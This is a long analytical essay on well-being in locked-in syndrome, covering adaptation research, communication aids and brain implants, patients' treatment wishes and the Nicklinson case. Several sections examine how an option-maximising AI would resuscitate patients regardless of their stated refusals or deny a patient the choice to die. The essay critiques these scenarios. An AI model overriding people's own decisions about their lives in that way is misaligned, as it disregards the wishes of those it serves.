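In *Affective forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe two reasons why people mispredict their feelings. First, people focus too narrowly on the event. Someone who imagines paralysis thinks about not walking, while someone who has been paralysed for years spends much of the day thinking about dinner, the news or an argument with a sister. Second, people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of a misfortune and recover.

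The best test of whether outsiders' ratings are wrong is *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), which compared 49 patients with kidney failure and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, about every 90 minutes. At each beep, they rated how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times. This method avoids relying on memory, and it is harder to pretend to feel well 40 times than in one interview.

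The patients' mood averaged 0.70, on the pleasant side of the scale, and the healthy people's averaged 0.83. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.16), and the published figures suggest that the true gap is at most about 0.3. The healthy people guessed that dialysis would lower their mood by about a full point, from their estimate of 0.67 for a typical week to −0.38, on the unpleasant side.

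Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which would normally be a serious worry. But Riis and colleagues also gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and those who answered rated their typical mood at 0.74, about the same as the participants' average.

Dialysis limits people much less than locked-in syndrome does. It takes about three hours, three times a week, and most patients can still work, exercise and go out. The experiment shows that healthy people exaggerate the misery of a serious illness, but we can't infer from it how much they exaggerate the misery of near-total paralysis.

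The patients also thought that health mattered more than the mood data suggest. Asked to imagine never having had kidney disease, they predicted an average mood of 1.16, well above what the healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues conclude that patients don't realise how far they have adapted, and that it will be even harder to convince anyone else. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) examined whether people predict better when someone points out the narrow focus or the adaptation. Riis and colleagues cite earlier studies that make narrow focus the less plausible of the two explanations.

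### Has the mood changed, or the scale?

Response shift, a change in a patient's standards or priorities, is another explanation of the gap, and *Stable value sets, psychological well-being, and the disability paradox* (2013) applies it to survivors of brain injury. The two kinds of change affect measurement differently. If a man's standards fall and he now calls a day "very pleasant" that he would once have called "slightly pleasant", his rating has gone up without his feeling any better. If he has come to care more about his friends and less about football, his life may be going better by his present values, in which case the higher rating is correct.

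*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation involves judgement, coping strategies and features of a person's surroundings, as well as the fading of sensations, as when you stop noticing a smell after staying in a room. Treating all of it as measurement error would mean subtracting real improvements.

Riis and colleagues doubt that a change in standards explains their result, but one of their own numbers fits that explanation quite well. If patients used the scale more generously than healthy people did, by about 0.33 points, their guess of 1.16 for a healthy life would be accurate, since it would match the 0.83 that healthy people reported. The patients' own mood of 0.70 would correspond to about 0.37 on the healthy people's scale, so dialysis would lower mood by nearly half a point. But 0.37 is still far above the −0.38 that outsiders predicted. For that prediction to be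 right, the scale would have to shift by more than a point, so that patients said "slightly pleasant" about moods that a healthy person would call neutral at best.

Some direct evidence also counts against a large shift. Riis and colleagues cite a study by Jonathan Baron and others in which the gap between patients and outsiders was larger on scales with clearly defined points, which leave people less room to use the numbers differently. They also cite work by Heather Lacey and colleagues, unpublished at the time, in which the gap persisted on scales that people can't recalibrate. A modest shift could still hide a modest loss of well-being, roughly like the one the household panels found.

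### Does counting options repeat the outsiders' mistake?

A designer who infers misery from a count of lost options makes at least one of these mistakes, because the count does not change as people adapt. Healthy people who forget about adaptation can learn about it, but this measure would still give a patient with one reliable yes-no signal a score of 1 bit both in the first month after a stroke and ten years later.

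It is less clear that the designer also focuses too narrowly on what the patient has lost. Heitzig and Potham's formula includes every goal that the person can still reach, so a daughter's visit is counted, but it adds no more to the total than having the curtains open. The German partners underestimated how satisfied patients were with their families, but they knew that family was worth asking about.

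Spouses' ratings also reflect differences between patients that the formula misses. Partners' guesses on the single question had a correlation of 0.64 with patients' own ratings, whereas the formula gives two patients with the same letter board and equally reliable carers the same score, however they feel. On the other hand, a rater's depression wouldn't lower a patient's score under the formula. If an exhausted carer started missing signals, the score would fall, and it should, because the patient could then communicate less.

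The comparison with outsiders fails when the score isn't a prediction about feelings, as when capacity is used only as a safeguard. People also have reasons to avoid illness that are unrelated to mood, and Riis and colleagues mention meaning, achievement and identity. *The Anomalous Wellbeing of Disabled People* criticises the philosopher Dan Moller's explanation of the disability paradox but agrees with him that people value things besides happiness.

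Outsiders' judgements could also mislead a designer who uses them to check a measure. Salge and colleagues predict that people prefer highly empowered situations, and healthy people's judgements of locked-in syndrome would probably fit that prediction. Undark describes a survey of more than 3,000 healthy people in which over half said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in that condition. But this agreement would only show that the formula matches how healthy people imagine being locked in. A better test would collect ratings from healthy people and from people who have lived with the condition for years, and check which group's ratings the score matches more closely.

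## Communication aids and brain implants

Surveys compare different people, and patients who can communicate more may differ from the rest in other ways. Asking the same people about their lives before and after they get a new way to communicate is closer to an experiment. Communication is a good capacity to test because French patients who had recovered some speech were happier, and those limited to a yes-no code rated their lives lower. *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that quality of life in ALS is generally independent of physical function, with speech as the exception. Even people with mildly impaired speech had a lower quality of life than those who spoke normally. But ALS often weakens swallowing along with speech, so speech may not explain the whole difference.

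### Fifteen patients in Italy

The closest to such an experiment is a 2017 Italian study by Corallo and colleagues of 15 people who were locked in after a haemorrhage and received a communication aid. According to Yoshiki and colleagues, the participants were first tested about a month after the haemorrhage and again three months later. Average anxiety fell from 21 to 16 on the Hamilton scale, and scores for depression and health-related quality of life also improved. Yoshiki and colleagues call 16 normal, but the cut-offs in their table put it in the range for mild anxiety.

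The patients' main caregivers also became less anxious, had more energy and were more socially active. Linse, Aust and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Matters*, take this to show that the aid helped the caregivers.

The design can't show that, because all 15 patients got the aid and there was no control group. The first test also came a month after the stroke, which is close to the worst possible starting point. All the patients were in hospital then, and seven had gone home by the second test. Some patients and their families would probably have felt better by then even without the aid. If patients blinked their first answers to a helper and gave the second set through the aid, some of the change could also come from being able to answer more exactly. The questionnaires covered health, anxiety and depression, so we don't know whether the patients rated their lives as a whole any higher.

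A waiting-list trial would have solved most of these problems. Half the patients, chosen by lottery, would have received the aid immediately and the other half three months later, with both groups tested just before the second group received it. Making a newly locked-in person wait is uncomfortable, but where there are too few devices some people have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who.

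### Eye trackers

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films it. The light makes a bright spot on the cornea, and the computer works out where the person is looking from the position of that spot relative to the centre of the pupil. The user can type by resting their gaze on the letters of an on-screen keyboard, without a helper reciting the alphabet. They can also use the screen for email, the internet and room controls.

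People who get a working eye tracker tend to use it. Linse and colleagues report that users use theirs for several hours a day and describe them as indispensable. Linse and colleagues also cite a study of 50 people with ALS in which 96% of those advised to get a communication device accepted one, either immediately or after a delay.

There is much less evidence about whether eye trackers improve people's lives. Linse and colleagues found several one-time studies that linked eye trackers to better well-being, but only two that followed people over time, and the Italian study seems to be one of them. *Appraising the quality of tools used to record patient-reported outcomes* lists a Taiwanese comparison of 20 people with ALS whose title includes the claim that an eye tracker "improves the quality of life". Comparing users with non-users can't establish this, because the non-users may be worse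 off for reasons unrelated to the device. For example, people who refuse communication devices often have frontotemporal dementia, according to Linse and colleagues.

In France the bias probably runs the other way. In the 2013 survey by Rousseau and colleagues, patients with an electronic communication device gave their lives a median rating of +1.5, compared with +3 for those without one (p = 0.12). Patients who can speak don't need a device, so the users probably had more severe paralysis to begin with, and their lower rating doesn't show that the devices made them unhappy.

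Other studies add little evidence. In *Augmentative and alternative communication improves quality of life in the early stages*, Maresca, Pranio and colleagues (2019) tested simple aids with 10 people who had early ALS and were far from locked in. In *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome*, Caligari, Giardini and Guenzi (2022) describe a device they built for a woman who had been locked in for 15 years and could not use any commercial aid. Two years later they asked how satisfied she was with the device, but a person can be very satisfied with a device and still be miserable.

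### How a speech implant finds the words

Brain implants now do far more for communication than eye trackers can. The most detailed account is by Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Their participant, a man with ALS, could move his eyes and to some extent his neck, but only expert listeners could understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. The system works from his attempts to speak, in roughly these steps:

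1. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer takes two measurements from each electrode: how often nearby neurons fired, and how strong the signal was. This gives 512 numbers.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent numbers into a probability for each of the 39 speech sounds of American English, plus silence and a "blank" that lets the network line up sounds with signals that nobody has labelled in time.
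3. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English.
4. When the man stops, the system goes over the whole utterance again and a larger language model ranks the candidate sentences. This takes a little under two seconds, and a synthetic voice resembling his old one can then read out the result.

The language model is needed because the sounds alone are ambiguous. "Peas" and "peace" differ only in the last sound, and if the network can't identify which one the man attempted, the language model uses the rest of the sentence to pick the word. But a wrong guess can still be fluent English. One sentence that he marked as mostly correct came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

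| How the man communicated | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert interpreter | 6.8 | not reported |
| Typing with a head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | not reported |
| Implant, reading prompts aloud | 30.6 | over 99% of words |
| Implant, mouthing prompts silently | 49.7 | 96.5% of words |
| Implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 53% of sentences right first time |

With the newest decoder, word accuracy on prompted sentences reached 99.2%. Accuracy was lower in everyday use, where 53% of the user's sentences were decoded correctly. He corrected another 13% himself, rated 26% mostly correct, and rated the remaining 8% or so incorrect. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, getting 53% of sentences right would take a word accuracy of about 94%. The everyday results cover almost two years of use, much of it with older decoders.

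Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, put the record for a brain implant at 78 words per minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. They put natural conversation at about 160 words per minute. Newer systems skip the text stage. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a computer that turned a man's brain signals directly into a voice, and a trained singer with ALS who could sing a scale again. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article, the delay was 10 milliseconds and 94% of words were intelligible.

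Eye tracking can still be faster than an implant when the targets are large. When Card and colleagues had the man pick targets from 36 large tiles, he was faster with his gaze than with a cursor controlled by the implant. With 196 small tiles, he was more than three times as fast with the implant.

### Did anyone ask the users about their lives?

Dohle and colleagues reviewed 112 brain implant studies published up to the end of 2024, and only 20 reported any clinical outcome. Those 20 studies used 20 different measures, many of which test physical functions such as grip. A few used general health questionnaires such as the EQ-5D, on which paralysis lowers a person's score.

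Card and colleagues report no quality-of-life score either, although they include a video in which the man describes how the implant has affected his life. His behaviour is good evidence that he wanted the implant. Once he could use the system without a researcher present, he used it on 364 of 397 days, and he kept a full-time job. On a desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, getting what he wanted matters a lot. But this evidence includes no before-and-after comparison, and a man who volunteers for brain surgery to get his speech back may value speech more than most patients do.

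*Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes one locked-in woman who used a brain-controlled painting program by herself and reported a better quality of life and high satisfaction. This is only one case, and although painting is a way of expressing oneself, it differs from conversation.

van Balen, Ramsey and Vansteensel (2026), in *Relational personhood*, argue that the usual scales would miss much of the benefit anyway. Many people with severe paralysis already report a high quality of life, which leaves little room for improvement. What an implant restores, on their account, is the ability of a father and daughter to see each other as full persons, and they propose a new questionnaire for users and their families to measure this.

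The concern that scores have little room to rise is reasonable for the SEIQoL, on which German eye-tracker users already averaged 81 out of 100. It is less convincing for ACSA, because the Polish patients' median was +1 on a scale that goes up to +5. Nobody could answer the proposed questionnaire's sample questions before getting an implant, because the questions are about how far the implant helps someone to be the parent or friend they want to be. They would need rewording to measure a change. Designing a new scale because the existing ones might not show a benefit also carries some risk, since the new scale could end up measuring gratitude for the device.

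### People with no movement left

Conventional aids, from blinking codes to eye trackers, all depend on some remaining movement. One person in the stage-based review used a brain implant for seven years, at first alongside an eye tracker and then, as eye control failed, as the only means of communication. Starting to use an implant is harder after all movement is gone, because there is no other way to check what the person means.

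In 2017, Chaudhary and colleagues claimed to have got yes-no answers from four completely locked-in people with ALS by measuring blood flow in the brain through the scalp. The patients appeared to say that they were content with life. The journal later retracted the paper, so these answers aren't evidence about anyone's well-being, and we don't know whether the four were content.

In a 2022 case, also reported by Chaudhary and colleagues, a completely locked-in man with ALS had electrodes implanted in his brain. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* explains that he heard a tone whose pitch followed the firing rate of his neurons, and he learned to control the rate by listening. He needed the tone because, as Birbaumer (2024) points out in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, people can't sense the electrical activity of their own brain cells.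 Once he could raise and lower the pitch deliberately, he could use it to accept or reject letters. He spelled about one letter a minute, so a sentence that takes seconds with a speech implant could take him most of an hour.

Even if this man rated his life as good, he would be rating life with the implant. Anyone who can answer the question is no longer in the state we want to ask about. The closest we could get to direct evidence would be to ask people who regain communication what the period without it was like, and they would be relying on memory.

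The five most paralysed Polish patients could all still answer questions, so their good ratings don't show that the last step into total paralysis makes little difference. If communication is what keeps such lives going well, total paralysis removes it. More speculatively, Birbaumer argues that thinking and emotion depend on movement and its consequences, so a person who has had no effect on anything for years might also think and feel differently. Nobody knows how the lives of totally paralysed people are going, and we can't infer it from a capacity score of zero.

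### More options, or being understood?

If communication does improve locked-in people's lives, a defender of capacity-based measures can say this is because someone who can spell can ask for almost anything. The rival explanation is that communication sustains relationships and lets other people see who the person is. The two explanations are hard to separate because nearly every aid both increases what people can do and helps them maintain relationships. For example, the participant in Card and colleagues' study used his implant to control his own computer and to talk with his family.

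Some cases do favour the second explanation. A locked-in man in *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* found the eye tracker the least tiring of three systems he tried, but he didn't want one. It would have let him communicate without a carer and perhaps control a television. But he had full-time care and could already communicate quickly with people who knew him well enough to guess his words. Option-counting can partly explain his choice, since the formulas count other people's help and his carers already gave him most of what the tracker offered. But it doesn't explain why he put so little value on being able to do these things alone. A patient in a nursing home where the staff change every week might choose differently.

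Card and colleagues' participant asked for sound effects, so that saying "sad trombone" plays one. He has a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so this adds almost nothing to what he can say, but it makes him better company. The 11 German eye-tracker users named social activities as the most important area of their lives. When Paradromics (2026) announced that the first user of its fully implanted device could speak in real time, it gave the example of a phone call with her grandchildren. This is weak evidence, because a company will naturally pick a touching example, but wanting to talk to one's grandchildren is also very ordinary.

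Relationships also depend on having options. A patient who can only say yes or no can't tell a joke or ask a daughter about her day. Separating the two effects means asking whether extra options still help when they don't improve relationships, and whether better conversation helps when it adds few options.

A randomised trial could test this with locked-in people who already have a reliable letter board. The first group would get an eye tracker that controls the lights, the television and a large library of books and films, but can't send messages. The second group would keep the same board, and their families and carers would learn to let them finish their sentences and to talk about things other than care. A third group would carry on as before until the trial ended. All the patients would rate their lives on ACSA before the trial and after six months, without a relative or carer in the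 room. The first group should improve more if option-counting is right, and the second if being understood matters most.

The researchers would have to record how often carers misread the board, because better-trained carers would make fewer mistakes, which would also raise the second group's capacity score. They would also need roughly 60 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference of 1.5 points, because ACSA ratings in the French follow-up had a standard deviation of about 3 points. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the analysis adjusted for starting ratings. Dohle and colleagues could find only 80 people worldwide who had ever received an implant of this kind, so for now the trial would have to use eye trackers and letter boards, probably in several countries.

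## Patients' decisions about life-prolonging treatment

If a dead person scores 0 bits, an AI system that maximises people's options will nearly always try to keep a patient alive. Suppose a locked-in patient's heart stops, and resuscitation has a 5% chance of restoring the patient's one yes-no signal. A small chance of 1 bit is better than a certain 0, so the system resuscitates.

The effect on the family would rarely change this. Yoshiki and colleagues cite research in which feeling like a burden to caregivers was one of the reasons patients wished for an earlier death. But in Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, if a man has 1 bit and his wife has 10, she could lose about nine of her ten bits by caring for him before their total would be higher with him dead.

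### What patients say they want

Locked-in people's own answers are much less uniform. In the French survey by Bruno and colleagues, 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Half of the happy respondents wanted it, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. If everyone answered the question, about 23 happy people and 15 unhappy people refused, so most refusals came from people who had rated their lives at 0 or higher. Bruno and colleagues accept that this makes the happy ratings harder to interpret. Some of these people may have been less happy than their ratings suggest. Others may have been content but afraid that a cardiac arrest would cause more brain damage and take away their remaining ability to communicate. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so we don't know their reasons.

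Refusing resuscitation is also different from wanting to die now. Of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia, four (7%) wanted it, although 53% had considered it at some point.

In 2007, 67% of Rousseau and colleagues' respondents wanted resuscitation if needed, compared with about 42% in the Bruno survey of the same patient association a few months later. The two samples probably overlap, so much of the gap may come from the wording or from who filled in the form. Of the 23 people in Rousseau and colleagues' follow-up who had wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still wanted it in 2013. A six-year-old answer is therefore a poor guide to what a patient wants today. Patients as a group may not have become less willing, though, because Rousseau and colleagues don't report how many people changed their minds in the other direction.

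The Polish ALS patients were more consistently in favour of treatment. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 would again choose invasive ventilation and tube feeding. The other two had declined invasive ventilation and breathed with the help of a mask. The 17 include all 12 patients who had started invasive ventilation in an emergency and at least six of the eight who rated their lives below 0. A person can therefore rate their life as bad and still want treatment that prolongs it. On a 20-item questionnaire about hastened death, the median score was 4.5, and two patients reached 10, the threshold for a clinically relevant wish to die sooner.

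| Where and when | Law at the time | Wish to die | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2008 (Bruno and colleagues) | Euthanasia and assisted suicide illegal | 4 of 59 wished for euthanasia | 58% against resuscitation |
| France, 2007 and 2013 (Rousseau and colleagues) | Euthanasia and assisted suicide illegal | 2 people wished for euthanasia in 2007 | 15 of 23 still wanted resuscitation in 2013 |
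| Poland, 2016–17 (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues) | No legal way to stop invasive ventilation | 2 of 19 had a clinically relevant wish for hastened death | 17 of 19 would choose ventilation and tube feeding again |
| Belgium, published 2013 | Euthanasia legal | 2 of 8 were considering euthanasia | 2 had considered it in the past |
| United States, published 2003 | Assisted dying illegal in almost every state | 1 of 14 wished to die | 6 had considered euthanasia and rejected it |

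The Belgian and American figures come from the review by Yoshiki and colleagues. They report a range of 27% to 68% for thoughts of suicide or euthanasia, but the 68% is the apparent mistake described above. Without it, the highest figure in their table is 53%, the share of Bruno's respondents who had considered euthanasia.

The law affects how much we can learn from these answers. French patients who wished for euthanasia couldn't have had it, so some may not have thought seriously about it. The Polish patients may have found it easier to approve of ventilation because they had no legal way to stop it. Belgium is the only country in the table where a national law would have let patients act on a wish for euthanasia, but eight people are too few to show whether that makes a difference. The American study also has some evidence about decisions. Doble and colleagues found that none of the surviving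 patients had an order against resuscitation, although caregivers supplied most of the information.

Most of the people asked did not want to die, but many of them still wanted to limit what doctors would do to keep them alive. Their answers don't support a general rule for or against survival, even though all these studies leave out people who refused treatment and died.

### Tony Nicklinson

Tony Nicklinson had a stroke in June 2005, aged 51, on a business trip to Athens. Afterwards he could move only his head and eyes. He spelled out words by blinking at letters on a transparent board that his wife held up, and later he got a computer he controlled by blinking. The High Court's *Nicklinson v MOJ* (2012) records that it still took him about three hours to write what someone without a disability could write in 20 minutes. He spent his mornings on his memoirs and his afternoons watching television.

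He called his life "dull, miserable, demeaning, undignified and intolerable". He said the misery came from many small things, such as constant dribbling and having to wait for carers before he could use the toilet. He had wanted to die since 2007.

An earlier ruling in the case, the High Court's *Nicklinson v MoJ* (2012), quotes a statement in which Nicklinson says he was not depressed and had had more than six years to think. He conceded that the doctors in Athens had reasonably assumed he wanted to live, since he had asked for the ambulance, but he objected to losing the choice after they had saved him. An able-bodied person could lawfully end their own life, and a patient who depended on a ventilator could lawfully refuse it, but Nicklinson's only lawful way to die was to refuse food and water. He wrote that he would be lucky to get cancer, because he could then refuse treatment for it.

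Nicklinson asked the High Court to declare that a doctor could lawfully end his life. He thought he would probably want to die in a year or two, not necessarily immediately, and he wanted to be able to choose the time. The court refused on 16 August 2012. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Nicklinson and another) v Ministry of Justice* (2014), he then refused food, fluids and medical treatment, and he died of pneumonia on 22 August. His widow continued the case, and the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in 2014 by seven justices to two.

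The High Court heard a second case at the same time, from a man it called Martin, who had a brainstem stroke at 43. Martin loved his family, enjoyed their company and liked to read, but he found his life undignified and intolerable and wanted to end it as soon as possible. An objective-list theorist would recognise several good things in that life. After losing in the High Court, he also tried to starve himself, but gave up in distressing circumstances. He may have been less sure than he had said, or he may have stopped only because starvation is a terrible way to die.

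People who go to court over this are likely to be unusually determined, so we can't infer from these cases how common the wish to die is. The cases do show that some locked-in people still want to die after years of thinking about it and with devoted families around them.

### Having the option and using it

Nicklinson asked for the option to die, and a capacity-based measure can count that option in his favour until he uses it. A simplified patient who has one perfect yes-no signal and expects to live another 20 years would score 1 bit. If being dead counts as a possible goal, a reliable way to die would raise his score to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and using it would reduce his score to 0.

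Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula compares the gain with the loss. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and no reduction for delay, each year adds a penalty of 1/2 if he never gets the option, 1/3 while he has it and is alive, and 1 after he has died. Twenty years without the option give a total penalty of 10. The total is the same if he gets the option and uses it after 15 years (15 × 1/3 + 5 × 1). The robot would therefore give him the option only if it expected him to wait more than 15 years before using it. If he also had a fully reliable 32-item letter board, and so started with 5 bits, the robot would give him the option only if it expected him to wait until about the last week of the 20 years.

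Nicklinson expected to wait a year or two, so the robot would have refused him. Yet he said his aim was to "empower people so that they can make the choice for themselves".

A safeguard on capacity could avoid this problem by restricting only what the AI does to people, leaving them free to give up options themselves. Similarly, English law required doctors to respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment but prohibited them from giving a lethal injection, even at the patient's request. An AI system that followed this rule would respect the French patients' refusals of resuscitation, but it would not have helped Nicklinson, who needed somebody else to end his life.

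### Should patients wait before deciding?

Bruno and colleagues propose that when someone who has recently become locked in asks to die, doctors should take the request seriously but suggest waiting until the patient's well-being has settled, which may take as long as a year. They start from the usual legal conditions for an assisted death, unbearable suffering and a situation that can't be reversed. The paralysis may be permanent from the first week, but nobody can know whether the misery is until the patient has had time to adapt. Yoshiki and colleagues also support a waiting period.

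There is some good evidence that a locked-in patient's wish to die can fade with time. In the French survey, people who had been locked in for longer were happier. One of the two people who wished for euthanasia in 2007 took part in the 2013 follow-up and no longer wished for it. Bruno and colleagues cite an older study of seven long-term survivors, in which four had had suicidal thoughts but all seven wanted life-sustaining treatment. A new way to communicate may also become available while a patient waits, and a death can't be undone if the patient would have changed their mind.

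The case is weakest on timing, because most of the French patients had been locked in for years, so their answers can't show whether ratings settle after six months, one year or three. Patients who have survived longer may also be happier partly because unhappier patients died, and more than a quarter of the respondents were unhappy even after a year or more. A year's wait would have made no difference to Nicklinson, who still wanted to die seven years after his stroke. Paul Lamb, who joined the appeal by Nicklinson's widow, wanted to die more than 20 years after a car crash that left him able to move only his right hand.

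Waiting can also remove the choice it is meant to protect. A patient who depends on a ventilator in the first weeks after a stroke may be able to die by refusing it, but a year later may breathe unaided and have no treatment left to refuse. If the law forbids anyone to help the patient die, the option is lost for good, which is close to Nicklinson's complaint. A waiting period is much easier to defend if the patient will still have a lawful way to die when it ends.

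Bruno and colleagues say doctors should propose the wait. Making it compulsory would conflict with the right to refuse treatment in England. In 2002, a woman there who was paralysed and on a ventilator asked her doctors to turn it off, and they refused. As the UK Supreme Court explains, the judge found that she was competent to decide, so the choice was hers, and continuing to ventilate her was a trespass to her person.

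The reasons for waiting are weaker for people with ALS. On average they die within two years unless they get help with breathing and feeding, so a year's wait would take up a large part of the time they have. They can also think about ventilation before they need it, if somebody tells them about it in time. The Polish patients who started ventilation in an emergency without prior information would have benefited more from being told earlier than from a waiting period.

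### Would the earlier self want to prevent it?

In the comments on Cannell's essay, JenniferRM asked how an empowerment-maximising AI would treat someone who decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell agreed that an AI that cared only about that person's empowerment wouldn't want them to give up, though by then the person might be too powerful for its wishes to matter. JenniferRM replied that if people have to overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they might validly want, the design has failed.

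Another commenter, Stephen Zhao, made the objection more general by noting that people often choose to give up options, for example when they take a trip in a submarine or have themselves tied to a tree in a protest. He thought suicide was the clearest case, and described the nightmare of someone who wants to die, can't, and feels worse and worse.

Cannell answered that preventing suicide counts in favour of empowerment, because any fully aligned AI would do the same. He imagines a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray strikes his brain and causes a benign tumour. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted the AI to protect him, and Cannell holds that this earlier wish outweighs the later one. Even the suicidal Bob would probably accept a cure if there were one. Cannell adds that most people don't want others to kill themselves, and that most of a person's surviving future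 selves would be glad to be alive. An AI that acted on what everyone would want after long reflection would therefore prevent suicide.

The example is persuasive mainly because Bob's wish comes from a malfunction that the AI can fix. If an AI could have cured Nicklinson's paralysis, he would very probably have accepted, and there would have been no conflict. But his doctors had no cure, and he based his wish to die on facts about his daily life. If an AI can't remove the cause of the suffering, Cannell's argument depends on giving priority to the earlier self.

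However, before people become locked in, they may not want to be kept alive in that condition. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* (Demertzi, Jox and colleagues, 2014), the survey that Undark describes, reports that 56% of 3,332 people attending conferences, about half of them clinicians, did not want to be kept alive if they were locked in. If one of them had a stroke, became locked in and came to enjoy life again, an AI that deferred to their earlier preference would let a contented person die.

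Cannell could reply that the healthy self was badly informed, and there is good evidence that healthy people are too pessimistic about life with paralysis. But by that standard, the AI should usually listen to the later self, who knows what the condition is like. Nicklinson, who wanted to die, had lived with it for seven years. The AI could save both him and the contented patient only by siding with whichever self wants to live. That rule is consistent, but it is a preference for survival, and respect for the earlier self does not support it.

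Cannell's appeal to what other people want has a similar problem, because counting everybody's wishes about everybody else would overrule some people about their own lives. In the European survey, 75% opposed withdrawing treatment from locked-in patients. If everyone answered both this question and the one about their own treatment, at least 31% opposed withdrawal for patients in general but would not want to be kept alive themselves. The difference between what people want for themselves and for others may depend on culture, since *Ethics of life-sustaining treatment in locked-in syndrome* (2020), a Chinese survey, did not find it. The appeal to surviving future selves is weaker still, because it leaves out the futures in which the person died.

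Kok, van Erp and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, reviewed 30 publications about patients who are in a coma or only partly conscious. They found an unresolved debate among medical ethicists over whether past or present wishes should come first, and that many writers give more weight to past statements that were specific and well informed. By that standard, an opinion about locked-in syndrome given at a conference is weak evidence, as is a casual remark to a husband about not wanting to live "like a vegetable".

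Locked-in people who can blink are in a better position than those patients, because someone can ask them what they want now, explain the alternatives, and ask again a month later. Past statements matter most if the person loses all means of answering. The best record would then be one the person made by eye movement after living with the condition for some time, and kept up to date, since wishes about resuscitation can change over the years.

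## Philosophical arguments about lost options and adapted preferences

Philosophers have offered two reasons to overrule a locked-in patient's own view of their life. One is that losing options makes a life worse, so we can know that paralysis is bad for people without asking them. The other is that patients who call their lives good do so only because they have learned to want less. Philosophers usually discuss both arguments in relation to disability in general, and some of the standard replies work much better for blindness or the loss of a leg than for locked-in syndrome.

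### The argument from lost options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the first argument roughly like this:

1. Having a disability is likely to leave a person with fewer options overall.
2. Having fewer options is bad for a person.
3. So having a disability is likely to be bad for a person.

"Bad" here means that the person is worse off than they would have been without the disability. Many defenders of the argument set aside harm from discrimination because hardly anyone disputes it.

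The philosopher Thomas Crawley defended a more careful version of the lost-options argument in 2020. He counts only valuable options and accepts that losing some of them can do good as well as harm, but he claims that with disability the harm is greater. Because a disability might bring other benefits that make up for this harm, he concludes only that losing these options is a real harm.

Critics of the first premise ask how anyone could count options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a choice between water, two juices and three sodas. That could be six options, three (water, juice or soda), or two (water or something sugary). The formulas for scoring capacity turn these counts into 2.58, 1.58 and 1 bits, and no fact about the drinks makes one of them correct. Disability can also add options. For instance, a deaf person can work in peace next to a building site.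 Crawley replies that a hearing person can get the same peace from noise-cancelling headphones, while a deaf person has no equivalent way to hear.

Crawley seems right about this, and with locked-in syndrome the first premise is hardly in doubt, because someone who can only blink has fewer options than before on any sensible way of counting. But the counting problem still affects the size of the loss, and an AI system that scores people needs a figure for that size.

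### When more choice is worse

The second premise is more doubtful, because extra options can make people worse off. Choosing takes time, and people regret what they didn't choose. Crawley answers that two or three attractive options are enough for anyone to agonise over, and most disabled people have far more than that. So there is no good reason to think having fewer options spares them much of this time and regret.

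A patient who can only signal yes or no might escape the burden of too much choice, but this is little comfort because too much choice is almost never a problem for people in that position.

One exception is that a new option can change the options a person already had. The philosopher David Velleman made an argument of this kind about assisted death in 1992. Suppose a hospital offers a locked-in man a lawful way to die. He declines, but from then on he is alive by choice, and he may feel he owes his exhausted family an explanation. He might have been better off without the offer. The formulas can count the offer as a gain, but they can't measure this harm.

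### Many routes to the same good

In the best-known reply to the argument, Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman point out that people can reach the main goods of life, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, by many routes, and that most people have more routes than they need. A blind person can get a great deal of aesthetic experience from music. In a passage quoted in *Disabilities and wellbeing* (Shepherd, 2018), Asch and Wasserman also compare disability with illiteracy. Reading is enormously valuable, but they see little reason to think that the best lives of our illiterate ancestors went worse than the best lives today.

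Asch and Wasserman limit this claim to "static" disabilities, in which a person lacks some function but isn't in pain or getting worse. ALS is not static. Locked-in syndrome after a stroke can be static, but Shepherd notes that 46% of respondents in the French survey by Bruno and colleagues reported moderate or extreme pain.

Crawley answers that having some route to every good is less useful than having the one that's best for you. A blind woman may love her job even though she would have loved being a surgeon more. People also want different things at different times, and a novel is no substitute for a conversation when you want company. Some options are also better together. A deaf person who lip-reads can't chat with a friend while watching a film. Similarly, a mother who speaks with an eye tracker can't watch her daughter's face while telling her something, because she has to look at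 the screen.

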